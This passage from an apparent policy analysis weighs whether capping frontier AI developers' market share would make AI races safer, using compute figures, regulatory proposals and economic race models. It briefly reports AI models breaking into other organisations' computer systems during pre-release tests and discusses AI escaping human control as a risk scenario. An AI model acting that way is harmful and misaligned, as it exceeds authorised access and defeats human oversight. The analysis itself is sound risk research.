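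Hadshar and Davidson, who don't discuss a market-share cap, suggest that governments could limit a lead directly by requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would keep the leader from getting too far ahead, however many customers it had.

A joint international project would also try to remove the foreign rival. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) covers the arguments for and against such a project and describes a preferred design. Elsewhere, Forethought compares projects led by the United Nations, a single government, private companies or a coalition of countries. One model for a coalition is Intelsat, which the United States and other countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites as a commercial service.

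A share cap could make any such project illegal, since the project would hold the entire frontier market. The cap and the project could coexist if the law counted sales toward the seller's share instead of the developer's. Hadshar and Davidson describe a version in which one project only trains and tests the underlying model, and private companies adapt it and compete to sell access.

### Would the leader use its lead for safety?

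The case for protecting a lead fails if the leader uses it to go faster, and developers' recent behaviour is reason for concern. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

By July, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had also said they supported a general slowdown. But the slowdown would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could check. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for slower development, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

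An opponent of the cap can reply that these conditions show how much rivals matter. A company that won't stop while others keep going is presumably less willing to stop when they are close behind. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) make the related point that concentration may let developers take more account of the risks they create, since competitive pressure can push them to release sooner and spend less on safety research. A lead makes it easier for a developer to be cautious, but it doesn't make an unwilling developer cautious. Vipra and Korinek don't rely on the leaders' goodwill, and suggest regulating the most advanced developers somewhat like public utilities.

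### When one failure is enough

For dangers such as loss of control or the theft of a powerful model, the relevant risk is the chance that at least one developer fails. If *n* developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 7.8 percent for four developers. Over ten years, it is 18 percent for one developer and 55 percent for four.

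The difference is smaller if developers' failures share causes. If half of each developer's risk comes from a cause that affects all four at once, the yearly chance of at least one failure is 4.9 percent instead of 7.8 percent. Evidence that different companies' models fail together therefore weakens both this argument against a cap and the argument that a cap would prevent simultaneous failures.

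The main objection is that a cap may not add any developers. The example market has four developers before and after the cap, so the chance stays at 7.8 percent. The *AI Safety Index* already covers nine developers. If each carried the same 2 percent risk, adding a tenth would raise the yearly chance only from 16.6 to 18.3 percent.

The reply is that a developer adds to the risk only if its models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a cap would help more developers reach that level. Suppose D's models are too weak to do much damage until the cap sends it extra revenue. The number of dangerous developers then rises from three to four, and the yearly chance of a failure rises from 5.9 to 7.8 percent. More rivals might also make each developer hastier, as in an economic model that UChicago Harris (2026) describes.

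The risk of theft per developer would not stay at 2 percent if projects merged. Hadshar and Davidson point out that thieves would have fewer security systems to break into, but that a single project would attract more determined attacks, and sooner. If its yearly chance of theft rose to 7.8 percent, one project would be no safer than four at 2 percent each. They think merging is more likely to keep a model away from ordinary criminals than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal it.

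### The least cautious developer decides

Having more developers also creates more chances for an honest misjudgment. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides by estimating whether it would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too high, and the action happens if even one person acts on theirs, so the least cautious person decides for the whole group even if everyone means well.

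Publishing a dangerous model's weights is an action of this kind, because any developer that has such a model can do it and nobody can undo it. Suppose publication would do more harm than good, but each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one publishes is 10 percent with one developer and 34 percent with four. A 10 percent cap would require at least ten developers, and with ten the chance is 65 percent.

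Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group more than their own judgment suggests, for example by voting. If three of the four developers had to agree before any of them could publish, the chance of this mistake would fall from 34 percent to less than 0.4 percent. How developers decide therefore matters far more than whether there are four of them or ten. But a voluntary vote binds only the companies that take part, and a small developer that has just won its first large customers may not want to join.

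## The case that market share is the wrong thing to limit

Some argue that the danger from AI depends much less on which developers have the customers than on what developers build, how they test it and how well they guard it. A company can be dangerous without selling anything, and a cap on sales would not limit the riskiest parts of its work. Supporters and opponents of a cap, by contrast, both assume that moving customers from one developer to another changes how dangerous AI is.

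Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the closest published argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They don't discuss market share, but they want the law to cover everything a large developer does, including how it protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders.

### Danger before the first sale

A market-share cap applies to what a company supplies to others, but some harm happens before a model is supplied to anyone. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported that four of its models, including an internal research model, had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during pre-release tests. The research model had no customers, so a cap on sales could not have applied to it.

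Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if models develop dangerous properties, they will probably do so during training, when developers find those properties hardest to detect. Neither this danger nor theft depends on sales. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same model whether its developer has 5 or 45 percent of the market.

This position is weaker on simultaneous failure, where a developer's market share does affect how much damage one fault can do.

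### AI that builds AI

Developers also use their best models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work.

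OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, the company's AI agents that write and run code did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the staff. Hours are a poor measure of progress, though, because an agent may spend a day on something no person would have bothered to do.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. People still choose what to study, and over half of the successful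 four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention.

A cap on sales would not limit how developers use unreleased models in their own research. Suppose developers A and D, with market shares of 45 and 10 percent, each have an unreleased model that doubles the speed of their research. A regulator could learn very little from those shares about which of them will build a dangerous system first.

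A lawmaker could try to count a developer's own use of its AI as part of its market share. OpenAI already prices that use at the rates customers pay, and in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. But a cap limits each company only relative to the others, so all of them could still expand their research at the same time.

### Moving chips from customers to research

If a capped developer moved its spare chips into research, the cap could speed up the race.

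The best evidence on what developers do with idle chips comes from a restriction OpenAI placed on itself. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required staff to run it in more secure research environments. OpenAI tracked the chips it was using for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. In the following week, Astra-class models got 59.2 percent fewer of these chips and other models got 17.2 percent more, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of these chips and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

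OpenAI moved its chips between research projects, not from serving customers to research, and the figures cover only a week. But a cap would give a developer the same reason to find another use for hardware it had already paid for.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Labour includes work by people and by AI, and computing power means the chips that run experiments. In this model, doubling the chips alone would make progress only 37 percent faster, because researchers would still have a limited number of ideas to test.

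The table applies this formula to a developer that loses a third of its sales and keeps the same research labour.

| What the developer does | Research computing | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half its chips served customers; moves the idle ones to research | +33% | +14% |
| A third of its chips served customers; moves the idle ones to research | +17% | +7% |
| Cuts all its computing by a third | −33% | −17% |

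The first row matches OpenAI's even split in 2025. The second is closer to Anthropic's split. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026. A developer that already does mostly research has fewer chips to move from serving customers to research.

These estimates could be too low if AI keeps taking over research work. If AI agents did all of it and ran on the same chips as the experiments, a developer with a third more research chips could run a third more agents and a third more experiments. Its progress would then be a third faster rather than 14 percent faster.

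Some of the extra computing power would go to safety research, but probably not much. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At that share, a developer that moved 100,000 chips from customers to research would use 6,000 of them for safety work.

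### How far sales pay for research

Customers also help pay for research, so a cap could slow that research. In the table's second case, where a third of the chips served customers, the developer would have less computing power for research only if it cut its total by more than a ninth. Whether it would cut that much depends on its finances.

Anthropic's sales now cover its computing costs, according to accounts that became public in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure over a half-year in which its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

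Anthropic's margin has since been thin. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that computing took 58 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter. Revenue was $16.8 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, or about $1.8 billion. Losing a third of its revenue would have cost Anthropic $5.6 billion and turned that profit into a loss of up to $3.8 billion, depending on how much it saved by serving fewer customers.

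Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to cover losses of $3.8 billion a quarter for more than eight years if its spending stood still. But its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It has also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that it owes much of that however little its customers use. Williams estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for it to recoup its commitments. A capped company's sales could still grow with the market, but not faster than its competitors' sales.

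OpenAI, by contrast, still spends more cash than it takes in, and investors already pay for part of its research. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, even though the largest developers' plans far exceed their profits. Investors might invest less if a cap limited the market share a company could win.

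A sudden cap would therefore probably speed up the capped developer's research at first, while it still had chip orders it couldn't cancel, and slow it later as money became scarcer. If the next few years are the most dangerous, the early speed-up matters more than the later slowdown. A government could reduce the speed-up by announcing the cap well in advance, so that developers ordered fewer chips.

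Another option is to limit research computing directly, the kind of rule Tadepalli's analysis supports. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements in training methods and found that the computing needed to develop the more demanding ones doubled each year. But he doubts how much compute caps could achieve alone.

### Rules for developers

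People who think market share is the wrong target would rather regulate the dangerous activity itself, through mandatory testing, liability for harm and legal duties on large developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place those duties on companies because rules tied to particular models go out of date. California's SB 1047, a bill that failed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That September, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

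Their alternative is a law that applies to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. It would cover a developer with a huge research budget and no product, which a market-share cap would miss. They leave open what the law should require.

The largest developers have made more specific proposals. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies, which disagree most about whether a government should be able to stop a release.

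| Company | Proposed check | Could it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models | Yes |
| OpenAI | CAISI, the existing US testing centre, evaluates models before release | No, under OpenAI's June blueprint |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Not at the government's discretion |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses powerful models and the data centres that train them | Yes, by refusing a licence |
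| Meta | Developers give the government partly trained models and technical staff | No |

Khan (2026) gives the answer for OpenAI in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology.

A test just before release misses the same dangers as a cap on sales, since a developer can use a model for months of internal research before anyone outside sees it. For those dangers, outside access during development matters more than a test before release. Meta rejects review before release, but its proposal would give the government access during training. Microsoft's would require advance notice of large training runs. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

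Liability applies whenever the harm happens, so a developer that had to pay for the damage its models caused would have a reason to be careful with internal models as well as commercial ones. Khan argues that liability is what would give OpenAI's other proposed obligations consequences, but the blueprint covers it in a single principle. Liability also has limits, because even a company with $131 billion in cash could not pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions.

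### Rules that favour the largest companies

Safety rules can protect the companies they regulate from new competitors. Suppose testing and audits cost every frontier developer $50 million a year. That is about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, but 5 percent of the revenue of a rival that earns $1 billion. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup would reach just as it tried to enter the frontier. A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would exempt small companies until they grew, and the government could pay for the tests, but neither measure is in place yet.

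Large developers can also influence what the rules say. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its testing methods together with the companies it tests. Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that developers should inform the standards but that the government must set and enforce them. By its account, no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks involved.

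Enforcement would need a capable regulator. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency would in effect approve any model it had no time to test. A supporter of a cap could argue that no agency will stand up to a company that dominates the market, and that the government should limit the company's size first.

Recent events give some reason to doubt that the government needs a cap to restrain the largest developers. By ARI's account, the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and had OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. But it acted case by case, without a settled procedure that would bind the next administration.

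A cap could make the regulator's job harder. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them itself, faster and more independently than private auditors could. If a cap helped more companies reach the frontier, the same inspectors would have more models to test and less time for each.

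## Whether more rivals make a race less safe

Opponents of a cap can argue that it would bring more companies into the race, and that a race between more companies is more dangerous. Most of the models economists have built support the second claim, but in one, a fourth rival makes everyone more careful. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what causes a catastrophe and whether a new rival brings its own resources.

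### Effort in a contest for one prize

A Tullock contest works like a raffle. Each of *n* equal players spends money to win a prize worth *V*, and a player's chance of winning is its own spending divided by the total. Nobody gets their money back. If a player spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, its expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. The player stops when one more dollar of spending would add one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If all players spend the same amount, *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*. Each player then spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

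With a prize of 100, three players spend 22.2 each, or 66.7 in total. With a fourth player, each spends 18.75, because an extra dollar does less to improve a player's odds against a larger field. Total spending still rises to 75 because there are more players.

If developers spend on speed, the fourth player makes the race safer when the danger depends on how hard the boldest developer pushes, but more dangerous when every developer's spending adds a danger of its own. The Tullock contest doesn't model catastrophe, so it can't be used to determine which assumption is right.

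### How careful the winner is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the risk of catastrophe, and much of the later work on safety races builds on its model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (for "enmity") measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

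Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *δ* raises its chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*, however many rivals it has. Turning a loss into a win is worth *s* × *e* to the team. The cut does harm only if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Adding teams therefore reduces the expected harm from a cut but leaves the benefit unchanged. The harm and benefit are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three, 75 percent with four and 80 percent with five.

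Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. The table applies the formula from Armstrong and colleagues with *e* set at 0.5. In the first column, taking risks matters a great deal for winning (*μ* = 1). In the second, capability matters far more (*μ* = 5).

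| Teams | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 3.00% |
| 3 | 63% | 1.60% |
| 4 | 68% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 72% | 1.30% |

More teams help only in the second column, where the risk is already low, and even there the fifth team makes things slightly worse.

Frontier developers release models and publish test results, so they know a good deal about one another. The case in Armstrong and colleagues' model that fits them best is probably the one in which every team knows every team's capability. In that case, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. Its safety level is that lead divided by *e*. Adding teams narrows the average gap between the top two, so the risk rises. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually reduces the risk. Splitting them would reduce it only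 in unusual conditions, and someone would have to keep the new teams from learning how capable the others were.

In this last case, a cap affects safety only if it changes the gap between the two most capable developers. Helping the fourth-placed developer catch up with the third would make no difference.

### Dividing a fixed pool

A cap moves customers and money between companies without creating more of either, so a model in which rivals divide a fixed stock of resources may fit it better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share of them into speed, which makes the race faster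 and more dangerous.

A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose *n* developers split a fixed amount of computing equally. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all the computing spent on speed. If it wins, the chance of a safe outcome is the fraction of its own computing that it spent on safety. A developer earns nothing if it loses or causes a disaster. Its best choice is then to spend (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of its computing on speed. The chance of disaster equals that fraction, which is 33 percent for two developers, 40 percent for three, 43 percent for four and 44 percent for five. In this example, going from two to three developers raises the risk more than the next two steps combined, so new entrants matter less in an industry that already has several developers.

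Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size beyond which firms keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if anyone succeeds. For example, suppose winning is worth 100 to a developer, a catastrophe costs every developer 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. If two developers are equally likely to win, each expects 0.7 × 50 − 30 = 5. With three, each expects 0.7 × 33.3 − 30 = −6.7, so all three would prefer that nobody build the technology. But a developer that quits while the others continue still faces the 30 percent risk and can't win, so it expects −30. All three therefore stay in the race.

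*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a two-player version of the same logic. A catastrophe harms a player equally whether the player or its rival caused it, so the harm cancels out when the player compares moving first with being beaten. A weakness of this argument is that it treats the risk as fixed. If a developer could make the race noticeably slower or safer by quitting, quitting looks better than the example suggests.

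The kind of rival added to a race can matter as much as the number of rivals. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government-backed project that put safety before speed could lower the overall risk and encourage private developers to be more careful. A market-share cap does not control which developers grow.

Giving every firm more resources makes a catastrophe less likely when the field is below the critical size, because firms spend enough of the extra on safety, but more likely when the field is above it. A cap takes resources from one developer and gives them to others, so neither result applies to it directly. But they suggest that giving trailing developers more resources is safer when there are few firms than when there are many.

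### When a fourth rival makes everyone more careful

Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists who built the fixed-pool model, had earlier reached the opposite result about extra rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer chooses how many restrictions to place on its AI. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The danger depends only on the least restricted AI. Any developer with tighter restrictions could loosen them to that level without adding to the danger, so all developers end up with equally loose restrictions.

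How reckless developers become depends on what each would gain by going a little further than the rest. That gain is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. The same fraction sets individual effort in the Tullock contest, and it shrinks with every developer after the second. The main downside doesn't shrink, because a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others it destroys ("dead is dead", as Polborn puts it). A single developer would therefore be the safest, two would be the most dangerous, and each additional one would make the race a little safer.

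Polborn gives a formula for the chance of catastrophe when risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Suppose a developer's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its AI, and winning is worth half as much to it as avoiding catastrophe. The chance is then 9.1 percent with two developers, 8.7 percent with three, 7.7 percent with four and 6.8 percent with five.

Polborn proves the result for developers that value winning no more than they fear catastrophe, but that condition is needed only when the number of developers rises from two to three. By the same algebra, a fourth developer lowers the risk as long as no developer values winning more than five times as much as avoiding catastrophe. That is a very mild condition for an industry that already has three serious developers, since a developer at that limit would accept an 83 percent chance of catastrophe for a 17 percent chance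 of victory.

Other assumptions matter more. One is that the newcomer is no more eager to win than the developers already racing, because the most eager developer sets the pace for everyone. If a fourth developer joins the three in the example and values winning twice as much as they do, the risk rises from 8.7 to 13 percent. The result also applies only to the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every developer drops all restrictions, because no developer can reduce the danger by being careful alone.

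The biggest limitation of Polborn's model is its assumption that ten developers with equally loose restrictions are no more dangerous than one. This makes sense if the danger depends only on the technology, for example if any AI with a certain amount of freedom would escape human control, because one developer's result would then hold for all of them. It makes much less sense for theft or accidents, which could happen at any of the ten. The model also has no budget for safety work, so a new competitor doesn't leave anyone with less to spend on it.

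### What it takes to accept a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race between today's developers during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing goes to research on more capable models. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. Going slower leaves more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of living with dangerous systems. In Gan's main scenario, the extra time to learn has the larger effect.

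A developer accepts another month of delay only if the hazard saved is at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Gan calls this amount the hurdle. The symbols are:

- *N*, the number of developers.
- *r*, the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- *κ* (kappa), which measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, being a month ahead of a rival raises a developer's odds against it by about 8 percent, and being a year ahead multiplies them by 2.5.
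- *π*, the leadership prize as a fraction of the industry's total value. The rest of that value consists of what each developer keeps even if it loses the contest.

To derive the formula, suppose that only one developer delays for a month. It is responsible for one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the total falls by only one *N*th as much as it would if everyone waited. The delay costs that developer *r*, because it gets paid later, plus *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. The developer waits only if the reduction in hazard is at least equal to the sum of these costs. Multiplying both sides of this inequality by *N* gives the hurdle.

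For three developers, *π* is 0.5 and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month, so one more month of delay by everyone would have to cut the cumulative hazard by about 0.083 before any of them would choose to wait. A single rule for the whole industry would have a hurdle of only *r*, or 0.25 percent, because no developer gains on another when all slow down together.

A new developer raises the hurdle because each developer is then responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to win the prize from. The prize becomes a smaller fraction of the industry's value, but not by enough to offset these two effects.

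| Developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The middle row is an input to the model. Gan takes the 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and picks the *κ* that makes three developers devote half their computing to research. Only the differences between the rows come from the model, and they suggest that a third developer adds 22 percentage points of risk and a fourth adds 6.

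The fourth developer has so little effect partly because research reaches its upper limit. All four developers use 95 percent of their computing for research and 5 percent for safety, which leaves none for serving customers. They can do this only because the model leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs, and a developer that needed that revenue could not race this hard. This is a serious omission if the model is applied to a cap on sales.

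The 75 percent is also at the high end. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though these don't assume a takeoff at full speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* would make three developers choose to spend half their computing on research. Even without any contest, they would go faster than that, because each ignores most of the hazard it creates.

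### Does a new developer add hazard?

In the table, adding a developer doesn't add hazard by itself. Four developers at a given speed are as dangerous as three, because each accounts for a quarter of the hazard instead of a third. Gan also considers the case in which each developer's hazard is fixed, so a fourth developer raises the total by a third.

The hurdle then no longer rises with every new developer. By Gan's formula, it is 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 percent for three, 8.0 percent for four and 7.5 percent for five. A fourth developer would make the other three slightly more patient, because it would take a share of the prize without making any of them responsible for less of the hazard. But it would also be a fourth source of danger. If all four kept up the pace of the original three, the chance of catastrophe would be 84 percent. They would go a little slower, so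 the chance would be somewhat lower, but Gan finds that the total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five.

This result follows the same pattern as the Tullock contest, where adding players reduces each one's effort but raises the total. It also narrows the disagreement with Polborn, because in both models a fourth rival can make each developer more cautious. In Polborn's model that caution lowers the danger, which depends only on the boldest developer, but in Gan's the newcomer's own hazard outweighs it.

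### Races with people and with language models

Real developers may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race of uncertain length. In each round, both players chose between a safe move worth one step and an unsafe move worth one and a half steps, which also had a higher immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but the more often the winner had played unsafe, the more likely they were to lose everything. That chance was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

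Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict how they played either. The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor, with the odds of an unsafe move about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. If both players had just played safe, a player's odds of making an unsafe move fell by about a quarter for each step that player was ahead.

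The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The effect of a lead was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they excluded each player's first move. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

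The experiment also had only two players, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it, so it can't show directly what a third or fourth rival would do. If people do hurry when they are behind, a larger field gives more of them reason to hurry, because three out of four developers trail the leader instead of one out of two. Reacting to rivals' unsafe moves could have a similar effect. If each rival has a 30 percent chance of making an unsafe move, a developer with three rivals has a 66 percent chance of seeing at least one.

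Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models and extended it to as many as five players. With three, four and five players, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model made unsafe moves 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano made them 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players.

GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent of the time when it was in last place. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano. When the prompt told GPT-5-nano to be a risk-taker, it instead played less safely when leading than when trailing. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe moves put players in the lead.

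These results are weak evidence about how the number of developers affects safety, because the payoffs in the larger games changed along with the number of players. Under the game's rules, each player earns 0.33 a round when three all play safe but loses 0.2 when five do. There was also no matching two-player race. In addition, a language model may not follow the game well enough for its choices to be informative. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, it recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time.

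### More racers or only more sellers?

Everything so far assumes that a cap would add developers to the race, but it might only give existing followers more customers. A follower that resells the leader's model is another seller but doesn't add a developer to the race. A follower that trains its own models but stays a year behind adds little to the race to be first, although it can still cause an accident or have a model stolen.

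Competing seriously in the race is expensive. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a contest in which every team must pay for its research whether or not it wins. In the model, only the most competitive teams take part, and Naudé and Dimitri expect the field to stay small because the technology is so hard to build.

Rough figures from late 2026 support this. If the whole market is worth $200 billion a year, a 30 percent cap would limit Anthropic's revenue to $60 billion, so about $21 billion of its $81 billion would go to other companies. Even if one follower received all of it, that would be less than half of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to computing in 2026. The money could still matter to a developer already close to the frontier, or to one that could use its new sales to attract investors.

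A cap could reduce the number of racers, because it makes the prize smaller. In a Tullock contest with *n* equal players and a prize of *V*, each player's expected profit is *V*/*n*². With a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 5 to enter, four players earn 6.25 each before paying that cost. A fifth would lower this to 4, so it stays out. If a cap cut the prize to 60, four players would earn only 3.75 each, and one would leave. The remaining three would earn 6.67 each. But a developer that trains models anyway, to serve the customers a cap sends it, has already paid much of the cost of entering. A cap can therefore discourage companies that are in the race only to win and help those that can survive in third or fourth place.

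If a cap does add a competitor, the right model depends on where that competitor gets its resources. When revenue moves from a leader to a follower, the industry's total resources stay about the same, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. When investors pay for new chips, the situation is closer to Gan's case, in which each newcomer brings its own computing power and its own hazard. The risk rises in both cases. Polborn's more hopeful result applies best to a danger that depends only on how far the boldest developer goes, and it applies only if the newcomer isn't bolder than the rest.

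The level of the cap also matters. In the four-developer example, a 30 percent cap wouldn't require any new suppliers, but a 10 percent cap would require at least six. They would all have to be new developers if the law credited each sale to the company that trained the model.

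## Whether a smaller prize for the leader slows a race

Most of the models above predict that a cap would make the race more dangerous if it brought in another developer. But a cap would also shrink the prize for leading, and a smaller prize usually makes developers more willing to wait. That effect can outweigh the danger from a new rival if customers are a large enough part of the prize.

### Release now or test first

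*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that can each release a new AI now or test it for one period first. A safe AI with the whole market earns 1 per period. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and its developer loses *L* and withdraws it. If both developers are in the market, they normally split it evenly, along with the profits and losses. But if one releases early and its AI proves safe, it keeps a share *k*, more than half, when the other joins later. A market-share cap would directly limit *k*.

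Suppose first that testing always reveals whether an AI is safe. The expected gain from releasing before a rival, beyond what the early period itself brings in, is then

δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½)

- λ (lambda) is the chance that a developer's AI is unsafe.
- ρ (rho) measures how closely the two developers' risks are linked. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 both AIs are safe or both are unsafe.
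- δ (delta) is the weight of the second period relative to the first.
- *k* − ½ is the early releaser's extra share of the market.

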